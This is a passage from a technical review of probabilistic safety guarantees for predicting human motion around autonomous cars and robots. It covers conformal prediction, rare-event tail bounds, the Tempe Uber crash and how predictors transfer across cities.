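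| Three, recalibrated in rounds | 11.0% (10%) | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three, recalibrated and retrained | 7.1% (10%) | 0% | 97.0% |

The rows for a single calibration show that the effect of interaction is hard to predict. With two vehicles, the prediction sets were far too large, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, all planning with prediction sets, the sets missed four times as often as allowed. An engineer who had tested only the two-vehicle case would have expected the error to be on the safe side.

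Binny and Dixit report success rates up to 9.6% higher in relative terms than those of other conformal methods (97.0% against 88.5%), but this gain needs the retrained predictor. With three vehicles, recalibration alone did slightly worse than a single calibration, and its misses were just over the limit. When Binny and Dixit ran more rounds, the sets from recalibration alone began to change again, which suggests that the fixed point was unstable. The condition behind the guarantee therefore probably did not hold in that case.

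The method has another drawback outside a simulator. It learns the right margin from how others respond, but it starts with a car that has no margin, and that car collided in 43% of the two-vehicle runs.

### Limiting the reaction in advance

A safer order is to begin with a radius that is certainly too large and reduce it only as far as the evidence allows. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, do this in episodes. In each one the machine uses the same planning rule and radius for a batch of runs, 1,000 in the main experiment. The engineers calibrate on that batch and then choose the next radius so that it also covers whatever change in behaviour the new plan could cause:

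$$r_{\text{new}} \ge q + \kappa\,\lvert r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}} \rvert.$$

Here $q$ is the radius that the latest batch calls for. The constant κ limits how many metres people's paths can shift when the radius changes by one metre. It is the product of two limits, one on how much the plan changes with the radius and one on how much people's paths change with the plan. When $q$ is smaller than the old radius and κ is below 1, the smallest radius that satisfies the inequality is

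$$r_{\text{new}} = \frac{q + \kappa\, r_{\text{old}}}{1+\kappa}.$$

Suppose the old radius is 2 m, the latest batch requires 1 m and κ is 0.25. The new radius is 1.2 m. Going from 2 m to 1.2 m can shift people's paths by at most 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 m, and the 0.2 m added to the required 1 m covers that shift.

This guarantee applies to every episode, including the early ones, and covers the whole trajectory. In the experiments, each new plan had at least a 90% probability of being safe, with 95% confidence that the preceding batch was representative. The 95% applies to each batch separately, so over 20 episodes the guarantee might well not hold in one of them.

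In the first experiment, a car drove past a simulated pedestrian who moved away from it, while the predictor assumed that the pedestrian would ignore it. The radius shrank and settled at about 0.78 m, with coverage at or above the 90% target throughout. When Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues recalibrated without the extra term, coverage fell almost to zero in the early episodes and recovered once the radius had stabilised. With a single calibration at the start the radius was about 0.54 m, and coverage stayed near zero. (The car did not necessarily hit anyone, since this pedestrian left the predicted region by backing away.)

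The second experiment put a quadcopter among five others. The radius began at 8 m, and the radius calculated from the first batch was about 1.31 m. With κ = 0.6, the formula gives 3.82 m for the next episode, and by the fifth the radius had fallen to 1.02 m. The quadcopter also made better progress towards its goal. But it was safe in all runs under every method, including those without the extra term, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether the correction is needed. Its κ was also above one third, the limit required by the convergence proof but not by the safety proof.

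The method depends most on κ. The proof assumes that a small change in the machine's actions causes a proportionately small change in people's movements. The simulated pedestrian satisfied this assumption because the force pushing the pedestrian away varied smoothly with distance. Real people often make yes-or-no decisions. Someone who crosses only when the car is at least 3 s away will wait at 2.9 s and walk at 3.1 s, so a difference of 0.2 s may change their later position by several metres. A κ large enough to cover that would be well above 1, and the formula would no longer apply. Engineers can estimate people's sensitivity from data, but the estimate will be too low if the data contain few people who were close to changing their minds.

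The starting radius is a second weak point. It has to be valid before the machine has any data about how people react to it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any permissible plan, which is essentially a hand-designed worst case. In dense traffic, a car with such a radius may find no plan and never collect its first batch of data.

### Changes the machine does not cause

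Behaviour also changes for reasons unrelated to the machine, such as fog or rush hour. Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, handle this by calibrating on synthetic data for the current conditions. The machine measures an observable condition, such as traffic density, and a diffusion model generates forecast errors typical of that condition. The machine computes a conformal radius from these errors, with a further margin for differences between synthetic and real errors.

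The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles and ten environments, which differed in how far the obstacles drifted sideways. The diffusion model was trained on data from five environments, and the other five were new to it. The target was 90% coverage. A planner calibrated on a single environment often broke the safety rule when it had to commit to its plan at the start, and synthetic data without the extra margin did not fully fix this. With the margin, both coverage and safety met the target in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor, so a low collision count does not show that the coverage guarantee held.

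The guarantee holds for each run as a whole, averaged over possible runs, provided the planner always finds a path and the margin is large enough. To size the margin, engineers need data from the new conditions, or from conditions similar enough to interpolate between. Getting such data is reasonable for traffic density, but harder for a change nobody has thought to measure. Computing time is another obstacle. Each planning step, including generating enough synthetic errors, took under 0.5 s, but the simulation advances in steps of 0.125 s.

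None of this resolves the circularity. Rahaman and colleagues leave changes caused by the machine's own behaviour to future work. People's reaction to a plan is unknown until the car carries it out, unlike traffic density, which stays much the same whichever plan the car picks.

### Guarantees on average over time

Adaptive conformal inference makes no assumption about why people's behaviour changes. Gibbs and Candès introduced it in 2021, and Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, apply it to safety filters. After every forecast, the machine checks whether the outcome fell inside the set and adjusts the failure rate it uses for the next one:

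$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here α is the target failure rate, $\alpha_t$ is the rate used at step $t$, λ sets the size of the adjustments, and $\text{err}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.045, which makes the next prediction set larger. A hit raises it by 0.005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The long-run guarantee follows from simple bookkeeping. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the set includes everything, so the next forecast cannot miss and $\alpha_t$ rises again. If it goes above 1, the set is empty, so the next forecast must miss and $\alpha_t$ falls. It therefore always stays between −λ and 1 + λ, and hits and misses have to balance. Over $T$ steps,

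$$\left|\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max\{\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1\}+\lambda}{T\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. The argument does not assume exchangeability, so the guarantee holds however people react to the machine, even if they are deliberately hostile. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* is one of several recent works that apply conformal prediction to motion planning.

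Huriot and colleagues use the method to decide when a safety filter should take over. Their filter uses a neural network to estimate how safe each action is, and intervenes sooner when recent estimates have been too optimistic. In a simulated driving task with no people in it, a car with a fixed-threshold filter spent 140 of 1,000 steps in states that the network rated unsafe. With the adaptive filter, it spent between 20 and 54, depending on the target rate. At the adaptive filter's strictest setting, the car reached 0.80 goals per run, compared with 1.16 with the fixed filter and 5.92 with no filter. Huriot and colleagues describe the result as a soft safety guarantee. It limits how often the network's estimates are too optimistic, but the network may also be wrong about which states are unsafe.

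For encounters with people, the larger problem is that coverage is averaged over the whole history, not assured at any particular moment. Suppose a car makes ten forecasts a second for a pedestrian who is standing still. After 80 hits in a row, $\alpha_t$ has risen from 0.1 to 0.5 and the prediction sets have shrunk. If the pedestrian then steps out and keeps moving faster than the sets expand, the car can miss 12 times in a row before $\alpha_t$ drops below zero and the set includes everything. The car has then missed 12 of 92 forecasts, or 13%, which is close to the 10% target. But all 12 misses came in the 1.2 s after the pedestrian stepped out, during which a car at 10 m/s travels 12 m.

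## Rare human behaviour and very small failure probabilities

A miss rate of 10% is good enough for comparing methods in a simulator, but a car on a public road makes thousands of forecasts a day, so any guarantee has to hold for nearly all of them. In *Limits of Probabilistic Safety Guarantees when Considering Human Uncertainty*, Cheng, Murray and Burdick (2021) put the required failure probability at 10⁻⁸ for each planning window of about 10 s, and argue that models learned from data cannot currently support that figure.

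### The argument for 10⁻⁸

Their argument has three premises:

1. A machine whose mistakes can kill people needs a failure probability δ below about 10⁻⁸ per planning window.
2. Published planners that learn human behaviour from data guarantee 10⁻³ at best.
3. Engineers cannot close the gap by asking the same models for a smaller δ, because the models are wrong about rare behaviour.

A car that is allowed to fail in one of every 1,000 windows of 10 s can fail about every 2.8 hours of driving. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁸ per window, the interval is about 32 years of non-stop driving, but a fleet of 1,000 cars driving around the clock would still have a failure about every 12 days. Cheng and colleagues use US crash statistics to estimate that the failure probability for human drivers is below 10⁻⁷.

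For the second premise, they looked for the lowest δ anyone had used with each type of model, in simulation or on hardware. It was 0.001 for Gaussian models, 0.01 for noisily rational models and 0.05 for quantile regression. The gap has not closed since, judging by the conformal planners in the previous section, which allow miss rates of 5% to 15%.

### The highD experiment

The third premise rests on an experiment with highD, a collection of vehicle trajectories recorded by drones above German motorways. Cheng and colleagues cut the recordings into 10 s pieces. A model takes the first 2 s and the surrounding cars as input and predicts a tube for the remaining 8 s. They then compare how often real drivers leave the tube with how often the model predicts they will.

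The test was designed to be as easy as possible for the models. Every test case had close matches in the training data, with similar traffic and a path within 2 feet (0.6 m) over the first 2 s, so no model was tested on an unfamiliar situation. The models were also given the lane each driver would end up in. A driver leaving the tube counted only if it happened within 2 s, since a real planner would have made a new forecast by then.

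| Model | Result on highD |
|---|---|
| Gaussian | Reasonable down to δ = 0.01, highly inaccurate below |
| Mixture of 2 to 4 Gaussians | No better at low δ |
| Noisily rational | Same as the Gaussian |
| Quantile regression (smallest convex tube that holds a share 1 − δ of the recordings) | Much better than the Gaussian above δ = 0.1, but deteriorates quickly as δ falls |
| Scenario optimisation (a tube around all the recordings) | Too cautious, with about 5% of drivers outside against 14% expected |

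The noisily rational model gives the same result as the Gaussian because Cheng and colleagues assume that the driver values only staying close to the best-fitting path. A richer reward would produce a different distribution, but the engineer would need to know that its tail was accurate.

Scenario optimisation is conservative, but the engineer cannot choose δ, because the number of recorded trajectories determines it. With 40,000 trajectories, δ reached about 10⁻⁴, and going further required too much computation.

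Quantile regression assumes no particular distribution, so its failure is more surprising. Cheng and colleagues repeated that test with a million artificial points from a known Gaussian, and the fitted regions were accurate only down to δ = 10⁻³. At δ = 10⁻⁴, a hundred of the million training points should still lie outside the region, which seems like enough to place its edge. The regions probably fitted their training data too tightly, as the empirical reachable sets did with their recordings.

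Models that infer intentions face a similar difficulty because they must identify a person's intention with near certainty. Suppose yielding and non-yielding drivers are equally common, and some measurement is Gaussian in each group, with averages four standard deviations apart. The car can then infer a driver's group with an error probability of at most 10⁻⁸ only if the measurement is at least 2.6 standard deviations beyond one group's average, on the side away from the other group. Fewer than one driver in 200 would produce such a measurement in a single observation. Further observations help only to the extent that they are independent.

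### A tube that reaches into the next lane

Even an accurate tube would be hard to use at these probabilities. Suppose one car overtakes another, each 1.8 m wide and in the middle of a lane 3.75 m wide, which leaves 1.95 m between them. If the forecast of the other car's sideways position has a standard deviation of 0.4 m, a tube of three standard deviations extends 1.2 m to each side and leaves room to overtake. If the forecast errors are Gaussian, the other car would leave that tube 0.27% of the time. Reducing that probability to 10⁻⁸ requires a tube of 5.7 standard deviations, or 2.3 m to each side, which would overlap the overtaking car.

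In the highD data, Cheng and colleagues found that their tube of five standard deviations extended into the neighbouring lanes, even though their model took into account which lane the driver was heading for.

Drivers do occasionally swerve into the next lane, so a better model wouldn't remove the problem. A set of predicted positions that includes those swerves must cover everywhere they reach, and the planner then treats that whole area as if the other car could be there at any time. A planner could instead weigh each swerve by its probability and accept a brief risk while overtaking. But it would then depend directly on these models' estimates of how likely a rare swerve is, which are poor.

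### From a missed prediction to a collision

The first premise treats a missed prediction as if it were an accident. Usually it isn't one, since the person must also move into the machine's path and the machine must fail to get out of the way:

$$P(\text{collision}) = P(\text{miss}) \times P(\text{in the path} \mid \text{miss}) \times P(\text{no escape} \mid \text{in the path}).$$

If people leave the predicted set once in 10,000 windows, 5% of them head into the car's path, and the car fails to avoid 1% of those, the probability of a collision is 5 × 10⁻⁸ per window. A model that fails once in 10,000 windows could therefore come fairly close to the required level.

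The last two factors vary widely between experiments. In Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' simulation, the pedestrian left the predicted region by backing away from the car, whereas 71% of the wrong inferences in Hu's adversarial trials ended unsafely. Engineers would have to measure these factors for their own machine, using cases that are rare.

Fleet records suggest that most misses are harmless. Waymo (2026) reports 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers had in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles without a human driver. Its forecasts almost certainly miss more often than once in 10⁸ windows, if they are anything like those of the predictor that Chakraborty and colleagues tested. Braking, replanning and other people's caution must prevent most of the harm. (Quartz (2026) reports analysts' caveat that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads.)

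So Cheng and colleagues' figure of one failure every few hours is a poor forecast of how often cars would crash. Their conclusion about guarantees still stands, because the proof covers only people whose behaviour stays inside the set it assumes. A low crash rate is separate evidence, available only after the cars have driven enough miles to measure it.

Replanning helps less with the guarantee than with the crash rate. The highD experiment already accounts for replanning by counting only the first 2 s. Shorter windows are also more numerous, so each must be less likely to fail. To keep failures 32 years apart, each 2 s window can have a failure probability of at most 2 × 10⁻⁹.

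Misses also tend to cluster. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) finds that prediction errors fall into a low-error and a high-error mode, and that the active mode changes over time. For one predictor, the high-error mode made up 6% of the fitted distribution on recorded highway traffic and 33% on nuScenes. If two successive forecasts each miss with probability 10⁻⁴ and the misses are independent, both miss with probability 10⁻⁸. If instead the second misses half the time when the first does, both miss with probability 5 × 10⁻⁵, which is 5,000 times as often. On backup systems, Cheng and colleagues argue that engineers can multiply the failure probabilities of independent sensors but cannot fairly assume independence for predictions of human behaviour.

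### How much driving would be enough

On highD, the lowest δ at which quantile regression was accurate fell in proportion to the amount of data, so a δ ten times smaller needed ten times as many recordings. Extending this line to 10⁻⁸, Cheng and colleagues arrive at trillions of kilometres. All the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion kilometres in 2018. The extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude, but learning theory gives a lower bound of the same form:

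$$N = \Omega\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + \frac{d}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $N$ is the number of recordings, Ω means "at least some constant times", and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different shapes the model can fit. The factor 1/δ applies to every method. But $d$ is 1 for a method that fits a single radius and may be in the thousands for one that fits a flexible tube, so the number of recordings needed can differ enormously.

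Conformal prediction needs far less data because it fits only a single radius. To give a finite prediction set, it needs at least 1/δ − 1 calibration cases, where δ is the allowed failure probability. For δ = 10⁻⁸, this is about 10⁸ windows, or about 278,000 hours at 10 s per window. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. At an average of 20 mph, that is 13.6 million hours, or 49 times the minimum.

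One fleet already has enough driving for a formal guarantee at 10⁻⁸, provided that its windows are exchangeable, but the guarantee would be of little use. With the minimum number of cases, the radius is the largest error in the collection, so one driver who cut across three lanes would set the margin for everyone. For a single calibration set of that size, there is also a 37% chance that the true failure probability exceeds 10⁻⁸ and a 5% chance that it exceeds 3 × 10⁻⁸. Windows from the same drive resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent windows.

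Splitting the data by context greatly increases how much is needed. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as rain, darkness or a school nearby, make 1,024 groups. If each group needs its own 278,000 hours, the total is 284 million hours, about 21 times what Waymo has driven, and that assumes all the groups are equally common. Some contexts are scarce even in a large fleet's records. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the country after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Those incidents may not have involved a wrong prediction about a person, but the total of 271 million miles doesn't show how many were driven in construction zones.

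There is still too little data for flexible tubes. Waymo's mileage is 0.04% of a trillion kilometres, and at its recent pace of about 50 million miles a quarter, the rest would take some 3,000 years, or about 300 if each car records ten other road users at a time. Sina Auto (2026) relays a much larger figure from Tesla, over 27.5 billion km with driver assistance, but that is still under 3% of a trillion and doesn't show how much data on surrounding traffic Tesla kept. Less data is available for robots that work beside people. *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* (2020) describes finding a large enough dataset as a problem even for ordinary probabilities.

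### Extrapolating beyond the recordings

Hydrologists estimate a once-in-a-thousand-years flood from a century of measurements by assuming that the tail of the distribution continues smoothly. Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, apply the idea to conformal prediction. They keep only the largest calibration errors, for example the top 5%, and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to them. This is the shape that the tails of most common distributions approach far enough out. The radius for a failure probability δ is then

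$$q = u + \frac{s}{\xi}\left[\left(\frac{0.05}{\delta}\right)^{\xi} - 1\right],$$

where $u$ is the error that 5% of cases exceed, $s$ is the scale of the tail and ξ is its shape. A larger ξ means a heavier tail. To allow for errors in the fit, the method uses the upper end of a confidence interval for $q$.

In simulations with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and δ down to 10⁻⁵, their recommended version reached its target in almost every setting. It fell slightly short at δ = 10⁻⁵ with the largest sample and a realistic predictor. They also tested it on 38 years of daily flow in the river Aare at Bern, where it gave finite and sufficiently wide intervals down to δ = 10⁻⁴. They left out the data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed too much, and traffic can change faster than the river did.

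Lowering the failure probability from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁸ makes the radius depend heavily on ξ. Suppose 5% of a car's forecasts are wrong by more than 0.8 m, and $s$ is 0.2 m. The radius at 10⁻⁸ is then 8 m if ξ = 0.1, but 68 m if ξ = 0.3. A sample of 1,000 cases has only 50 errors in the top 5%, too few to tell these two values of ξ apart reliably. According to *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026), the method's coverage is also asymptotic, meaning that it holds exactly only in the limit of unlimited data, and under certain assumptions.

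Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior*, fit the tail of driving behaviour itself, using highD and several other collections. A neural network predicts each vehicle's acceleration 0.2 s ahead, with a standard deviation. They then count how often the true acceleration is more than $z$ standard deviations from the forecast, and fit

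$$\delta(z) = \left(1 + \frac{z}{a}\right)^{1/k}, \qquad a>0,\; k<0.$$

On average, deviations of more than five standard deviations were about 71,000 times as common as a Gaussian implies, while the fitted curve was within about 12%. This supports Cheng and colleagues' third premise with much more data. But the factor probably overstates how heavy the tails are, because the network may have made its standard deviations too small. A Gaussian puts 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ of cases beyond five standard deviations, so 71,000 times as many would be about 4%, the most any distribution can have there if its standard deviation is correct.

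Chen and colleagues also put both distributions into a traffic simulator. The Gaussian drivers had no crashes in 35.3 million miles, where real drivers would have had about 70. Drivers based on the fitted curve had 3.1 crashes per million miles, close to the real figure of about 2. But the paper's test statistic implies that this rate is based on only about four crashes, so the simulator's true rate could be anywhere from 0.8 to 8 per million miles.

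The curve is much less informative at 10⁻⁸. With the values fitted to forward acceleration at one highD site, a bound that fails once in 10⁸ time steps is 130 standard deviations wide. At another site it is about 20,000 standard deviations wide. Even if one standard deviation were only 0.1 m/s², 130 of them would be 13 m/s². Ordinary tyres can't deliver that much, so an engineer who wants a bound at that level might as well use the physical limits.

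Other researchers extrapolate from near misses to crashes, so they don't have to work out how often a missed prediction leads to a collision. *NsBM-GAT* (2025) describes fitting an extreme value distribution to dangerous encounters and using it to estimate the probability of a collision. The results depend on choices that the data do not settle. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) uses the worst near miss in each block of time, because the alternative, using every event beyond a threshold, is highly sensitive to the choice of threshold. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) reports that estimated collision probabilities depend heavily on how the researcher measures danger. These methods produce a crash rate, which can help a regulator but doesn't give a planner a region to avoid.

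### Rules that people must obey

Cheng and colleagues conclude that engineers should stop treating human behaviour purely as a random process. They propose assume-guarantee contracts, in which each road user keeps to certain rules as long as the others do. One rule might forbid road users from misleading others about their intentions, for example by pretending to yield to a merging car and then speeding up to hit it. Learned models would predict what people normally do, and the rules would exclude the most dangerous rare events.

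Assuming that people follow certain rules would make the bound smaller and easier to inspect, but the guarantee would still depend on a very small probability. For it to hold at 10⁻⁸, people must break the rules less than once in 10⁸ windows, and no recording is long enough to confirm that for each context. Pedestrians in the Zurich recordings broke a simple speed cap far more often than once in 10⁸ windows. Drivers are less likely to break a ban on deception than a speed cap, since few set out to cause a crash. But a driver who slows down, glances at a phone and then accelerates without noticing the merging car does the same thing by accident. The rule would have to cover mistakes as well as deliberate deception, and mistakes are much more common.

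Explicit knowledge can still improve forecasts where they are worst. *Driving, Fast or Slow?* (2026) adds neuro-symbolic guidance, which combines a neural network with explicit symbolic reasoning, to three existing motion predictors. A gate applies the guidance selectively, leaving most forecasts unchanged. In the tenth of scenarios with the largest errors, the improvement was 9 to 19 times the average improvement over all scenarios. These are the right cases to work on, but they occur with a probability of 10⁻¹, and the contracts would have to hold at 10⁻⁸.

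## Why bounds fail to carry over to new settings

Even if engineers collected enough driving data to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁸, that figure would apply only to people who behave like those recorded. A company that sends its cars to another country needs a bound that holds for people it has never recorded. Bajcsy and Fisac describe safety assurance under generalisable and context-aware models of people as an open problem. A model can have either of these properties without the other.

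A model is generalisable if its bound stays valid with new people, places and tasks. In the notation used earlier, this means that for every setting $s$ where the machine will work, including settings without any recordings,

$$P_s\big(a^{H}_t \in \hat{\mathcal{A}}^{H}(z_t^{AI}) \text{ for all } t\big) \ge 1-\delta.$$

A model is context-aware if its bound tightens or loosens for the right reasons in a given scene. When a ball rolls into the road, the bound should loosen to allow for a child running after it. If the driver behind is looking at a phone, the bound should allow for late braking. When a crossing guard raises a hand to stop traffic, the bound should allow for children stepping out, but it can tighten for the oncoming drivers, who will probably stop.

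A bound can change at the right moment by coincidence, so it matters why it changed. Suppose a predictor was trained on recordings made near one school, where a ball in the road always came with a crowd of children on the pavement. The predictor may have learned to respond to the crowd, in which case it will fail when a single child follows a ball out from between parked cars. Engineers can test for this by removing only the ball from a simulated scene and checking whether the bound changes.

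Each of the three families has trouble with at least one of the properties. Hand-designed physical limits generalise well, since a limit on tyre grip holds in any country, but they are the same whether the driver is watching the road or a phone. Limits based on how people behave are tighter but carry over less well, as when the factory speed cap failed on a street in Zurich. Bounds based on traffic rules have the same problem. *Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty et al., 2025) describes a dense South Asian city where vehicles rarely yield, even at crosswalks, so a bound that assumes drivers give way would be wrong there most of the time.

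Planning-based models can carry over to a new city if the engineers know what people there are trying to do. Some goals, such as walking to a bus stop or a shop, are common everywhere, but the model has to include every goal that could bring somebody into the machine's path.

Data-driven models need recordings from each context. Li and colleagues had about 700 driving actions on average for each of their six modes, all recorded at one T-intersection and one roundabout. Nearly all the data for the roundabout mode came from that roundabout, and none of the recordings would help an engineer set limits for drivers joining a motorway.

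### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the car from a standard Volvo. The nearest crosswalk was 116 m away. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, investigated the crash and explained how Uber's software predicted people's movements:

1. The software classified each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other".
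2. It assigned a goal typical of that class. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would generally get the goal of following the lane. An "other" object got no goal, and the software assumed that it would stay where it was.
3. It predicted several possible paths from the goal and the object's previous positions.
4. If the object's class changed, the software discarded the previous positions.

The software assigned pedestrians a goal only if they were near a crosswalk. It could still extend a person's observed movement to predict that they would cross elsewhere, but only if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and it never classified this woman as one.

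| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
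| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car was travelling at 20 m/s. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², and the braking could increase by at most 5 m/s² each second, so the car needed about 42 m to stop. When the software first classified the woman as a bicycle, 2.6 s before impact, the car was about 48 m from her and could still have stopped. By the time the software predicted a collision, the car was little more than 20 m away. The software then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do in emergencies. The operator, who had been looking down towards a phone, began to steer 0.02 s before impact.

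Prediction was only one of several causes. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

Uber's test cars had covered the route about 50,000 times, so too little driving on that road was not the problem. Operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber had trained them for it. The company therefore knew about the behaviour, but its software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. More recordings would have helped only if somebody had used them to change the software's assumptions.

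The software used context, treating people differently depending on whether a crosswalk was nearby. A much cruder bound would have worked better. When the sensors first detected the woman, she was about 7 m from the car's lane. If the software had assumed that any object, whatever its class, could move at 2 m/s in any direction, it would have calculated that she could reach the lane in about 3.6 s, two seconds before the car arrived. The car would therefore have had to brake while it still had room to stop.

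That caution would have caused little unnecessary braking on this road. A one-day count at the NTSB's request found 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists on a stretch that carried 16,800 northbound vehicles a day. At the same speed on a busy shopping street, the crude bound would make the car brake for anyone within about 5 m of its lane, so engineers want a bound that depends on context.

After the crash, Uber added crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible pedestrian goal and made the software keep an object's previous positions when its class changed. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* says that in Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 s before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 s before it. Because Uber tested the software on the crash that had exposed the gap, the result shows that Uber fixed that gap but not whether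 others remained.

### Misread contexts and missing data

A context-aware model depends on reading the context correctly. Suppose it picks a context for each scene and uses a bound that covers a share $1-\delta$ of what people do in that context. It picks the wrong context with probability $e$, and the wrong bound covers only a share $q$ of what people then do. Overall coverage is

$$(1-e)(1-\delta) + e\,q.$$

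If engineers design each context's bound to fail 0.1% of the time (δ), the system misreads the context 2% of the time ($e$), and the wrong context's bound still covers 30% of behaviour ($q$), overall coverage is 98.5%. People therefore leave the bound 15 times as often as the engineers intended. More data for each context would hardly help, because misreadings cause 1.4 of the 1.5 percentage points of failures.

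Tightening the bounds makes a misreading more harmful. If the bound for people waiting at a kerb still allows them to step out, mistaking someone who is about to cross for someone who is waiting does little harm. But the car also gains little from knowing that most people at the kerb are only waiting. A bound that excludes stepping out lets the car drive past at full speed, but if the car misreads someone who is about to cross, it rules out the action it most needs to guard against.

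Rahaman and colleagues measured the effect of estimating the context wrongly in their simulated corridor. The machine estimates the context from how fast nearby obstacles move sideways during a short initial period. The synthetic forecast errors were closest to the true ones when this estimate was right, and the mismatch grew as the estimate got further from the true value.

Dividing the data by context leaves fewer examples to support each bound, even when the machine identifies the context perfectly. Suppose a company has 10,000 independent recordings. If it puts them all in one group, conformal prediction can give a finite bound with a failure probability of about 0.01%. If it divides them equally among 100 contexts, the lowest failure probability it can guarantee in each is about 1%. If only two recordings include a crossing guard, the lowest failure probability that a separate finite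 bound for that context can guarantee is one in three.

For a context without any data, Rahaman and colleagues propose pooling data from the nearest contexts that have some. Their simulation suits this approach, since four of the five new environments lay between environments in the training data. A ball in the road is harder to handle this way. If nearness is measured by traffic density, speed and light, the nearest recordings show the same street without a ball, so the pooled data would come mostly from people with no reason to run into the road.

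### Tests across cities and countries

Pooling training data from different places improves average accuracy. *Beyond Features* (2025) compares versions of one predictor trained on recordings from Stuttgart, from Sunnyvale in California, or from both. The Sunnyvale version did worse than the Stuttgart version even in Sunnyvale, because its dataset was smaller and less varied. Training on both gave the best results in both places. *DeepUrban* (2026) likewise reports that adding aerial recordings from Munich to the nuScenes training data reduced prediction and planning errors by up to 44%.

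These results are evidence against training a separate predictor for each city, at least when local data are scarce. But they measure average error, and a safety bound depends on the largest errors. A predictor trained on both cities could have a lower average error in Sunnyvale and still fail to predict a dangerous manoeuvre that occurs only there.

Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test, in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*. They trained a predictor on each of 24 datasets and tested it, without adjustment, on each of the other 23, giving 552 combinations. For each test, they measured the average distance between the true path and the closest of six forecasts over 3 s.

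They also trained a separate neural network to summarise each recorded scene as 32 numbers, and calculated how well the summaries from one dataset approximated those from another. The worse the approximation, the larger the prediction errors tended to be. The rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 would mean both measures put the combinations in the same order. A comparison based only on average speeds gave 0.62.

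The divergence, where a higher figure means a worse match, depends strongly on which dataset stands in for the other. It was 358 when Waymo's dataset stood in for nuScenes, but 36,602 when nuScenes stood in for Waymo's. Waymo's recordings seem to include most of the kinds of scene in nuScenes as well as many others. Geographic closeness did not guarantee a better match, since a Chinese motorway dataset matched two American ones better than it matched the German ones.

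An engineer could use this measure before a launch to check whether the training data resemble traffic in the new city. The check would be a useful warning but weak support for a bound. The network that summarised the scenes was trained on all 24 datasets, so the study does not show how well the measure works for a place outside the training data. The study also scored only the closest of six forecasts, so its results leave out how often the other five were wrong. The datasets come from eight countries, none in South Asia, Africa or Latin America.

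Retraining a predictor for a new place can make it worse in the old one. Westny and colleagues tested this with 20 pairs of datasets and found that predictors generally lost more accuracy on their original data when the two datasets differed more. A company that updates its whole fleet for a new city would therefore need to recheck the bounds in every city where it already operates.

Models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross are often tested narrowly. *TrajFusionNet+* (2026) follows a standard procedure of training and scoring a model on the same dataset. One of its two datasets, PIE, contains only clear-weather recordings from Toronto. A high score on PIE therefore does not show that a model would work in the rain or in another city.

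Bokkasam and colleagues built a dataset of more than 5,000 pedestrians from over 100 hours of driving in South Asia, and set aside 30% of it to test eight such models. They scored each model by the chance that it rates a random person who crosses as more likely to cross than a random person who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best model scored 0.71 and another scored 0.61, although both scored 0.86 on PIE. The best model's score fell from 0.74 by day to 0.65 at night, and the score of one of the other models fell to 0.51.

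The models seem to have been trained separately on each dataset. If so, the lower scores show that crossing behaviour is harder to predict in this traffic, but they don't measure how a model trained in Toronto would perform there. Without retraining, such a model would probably do even worse.

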